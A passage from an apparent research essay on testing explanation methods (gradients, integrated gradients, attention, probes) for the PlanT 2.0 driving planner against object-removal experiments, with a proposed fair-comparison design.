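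The condition about other objects makes a positive result easier to establish than a null result. If removing a cyclist clearly changes the plan and a placebo edit does not, the plan depends on the cyclist, and a map that omits the cyclist is wrong on that point. If removing the cyclist changes nothing, a map that highlights the cyclist may still be right, because another object may be enough to produce the same plan. Low precision is therefore weaker evidence against a map than low recall, unless the researchers have tested for such redundancy.

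By this standard, PlanT 2.0's attention weights clearly miss some objects that affect the plan. The evidence that they flag too many objects is less certain, because nobody has removed the flagged ones in combination. Panda and colleagues' ranking of individual objects in Alpamayo 1 does not yet meet the conditions on precision and placebo edits, so it should not be used to overrule a saliency map.

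### A fair comparison on one network

PlanT 2.0 would suit a fair test because it takes a list of objects as input, exposes its attention weights and runs in a simulator. Researchers could compute every measure on the same scenes without having to compare two different planners. They should first test each method on what it measures, and only then compare all of them with object removals.

| Method | What it should predict | Matching test |
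|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to position | Effect of a small movement | Move the object by 10 cm |
| Integrated gradients, distant baseline | Effect of moving the object out of range | Move the object to the baseline position |
| Attention weight | Effect of cutting off information from the object | Block attention to the object |
| Linear probe | Whether the activations encode the object's distance | Compare with probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy |

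The scenes should include some with one relevant object, some with two redundant ones and some with none. For each scene, the researchers would remove each object and each pair of objects in turn, then add each object alone to an empty road. They would average each plan over 16 random orders of the object list to reduce noise. With 15 objects, that comes to about 2,200 runs per scene, or 2.2 million for 1,000 scenes, which is practical for a network with 41 million parameters.

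Repeating the removals with a second set of random orders would show how reliable the reference is. If the two sets of removal effects correlate at r, even a map that matched the true effects perfectly would be expected to correlate at only √r with either set. With r = 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a map that scores 0.7 is doing very well. Ranking objects by distance from the ego vehicle would be a useful simple baseline, since it beat attention on Gupta and colleagues' human labels.

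*Attention Is Not Relevance* used two of the simulator's towns. Researchers could choose all thresholds in one town and report results from the other, including recall and precision at several noise floors. They should also select the objects to test without consulting any of the scores under comparison, because consulting them made Guo and colleagues' deletion test too easy to pass.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers could train one copy of PlanT 2.0 to brake for parked vans and another to ignore them, as Safaei and colleagues did with a patch in the image. They could then test every method, including removal, against a dependence they had planted. Training several more copies from different random starting points would show whether a ranking holds for the whole design or only for one network.

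The pattern of failures would also show why the methods disagree. If gradients predict the effects of small movements well but rank removals badly, the two methods measure different things. If gradients fail on small movements too, the likelier cause is how the researchers combined them into one score per object. And if many objects with high attention have no effect when removed alone but a large effect when removed in pairs, then single removals missed their influence, and the published precision figures for attention are too low.
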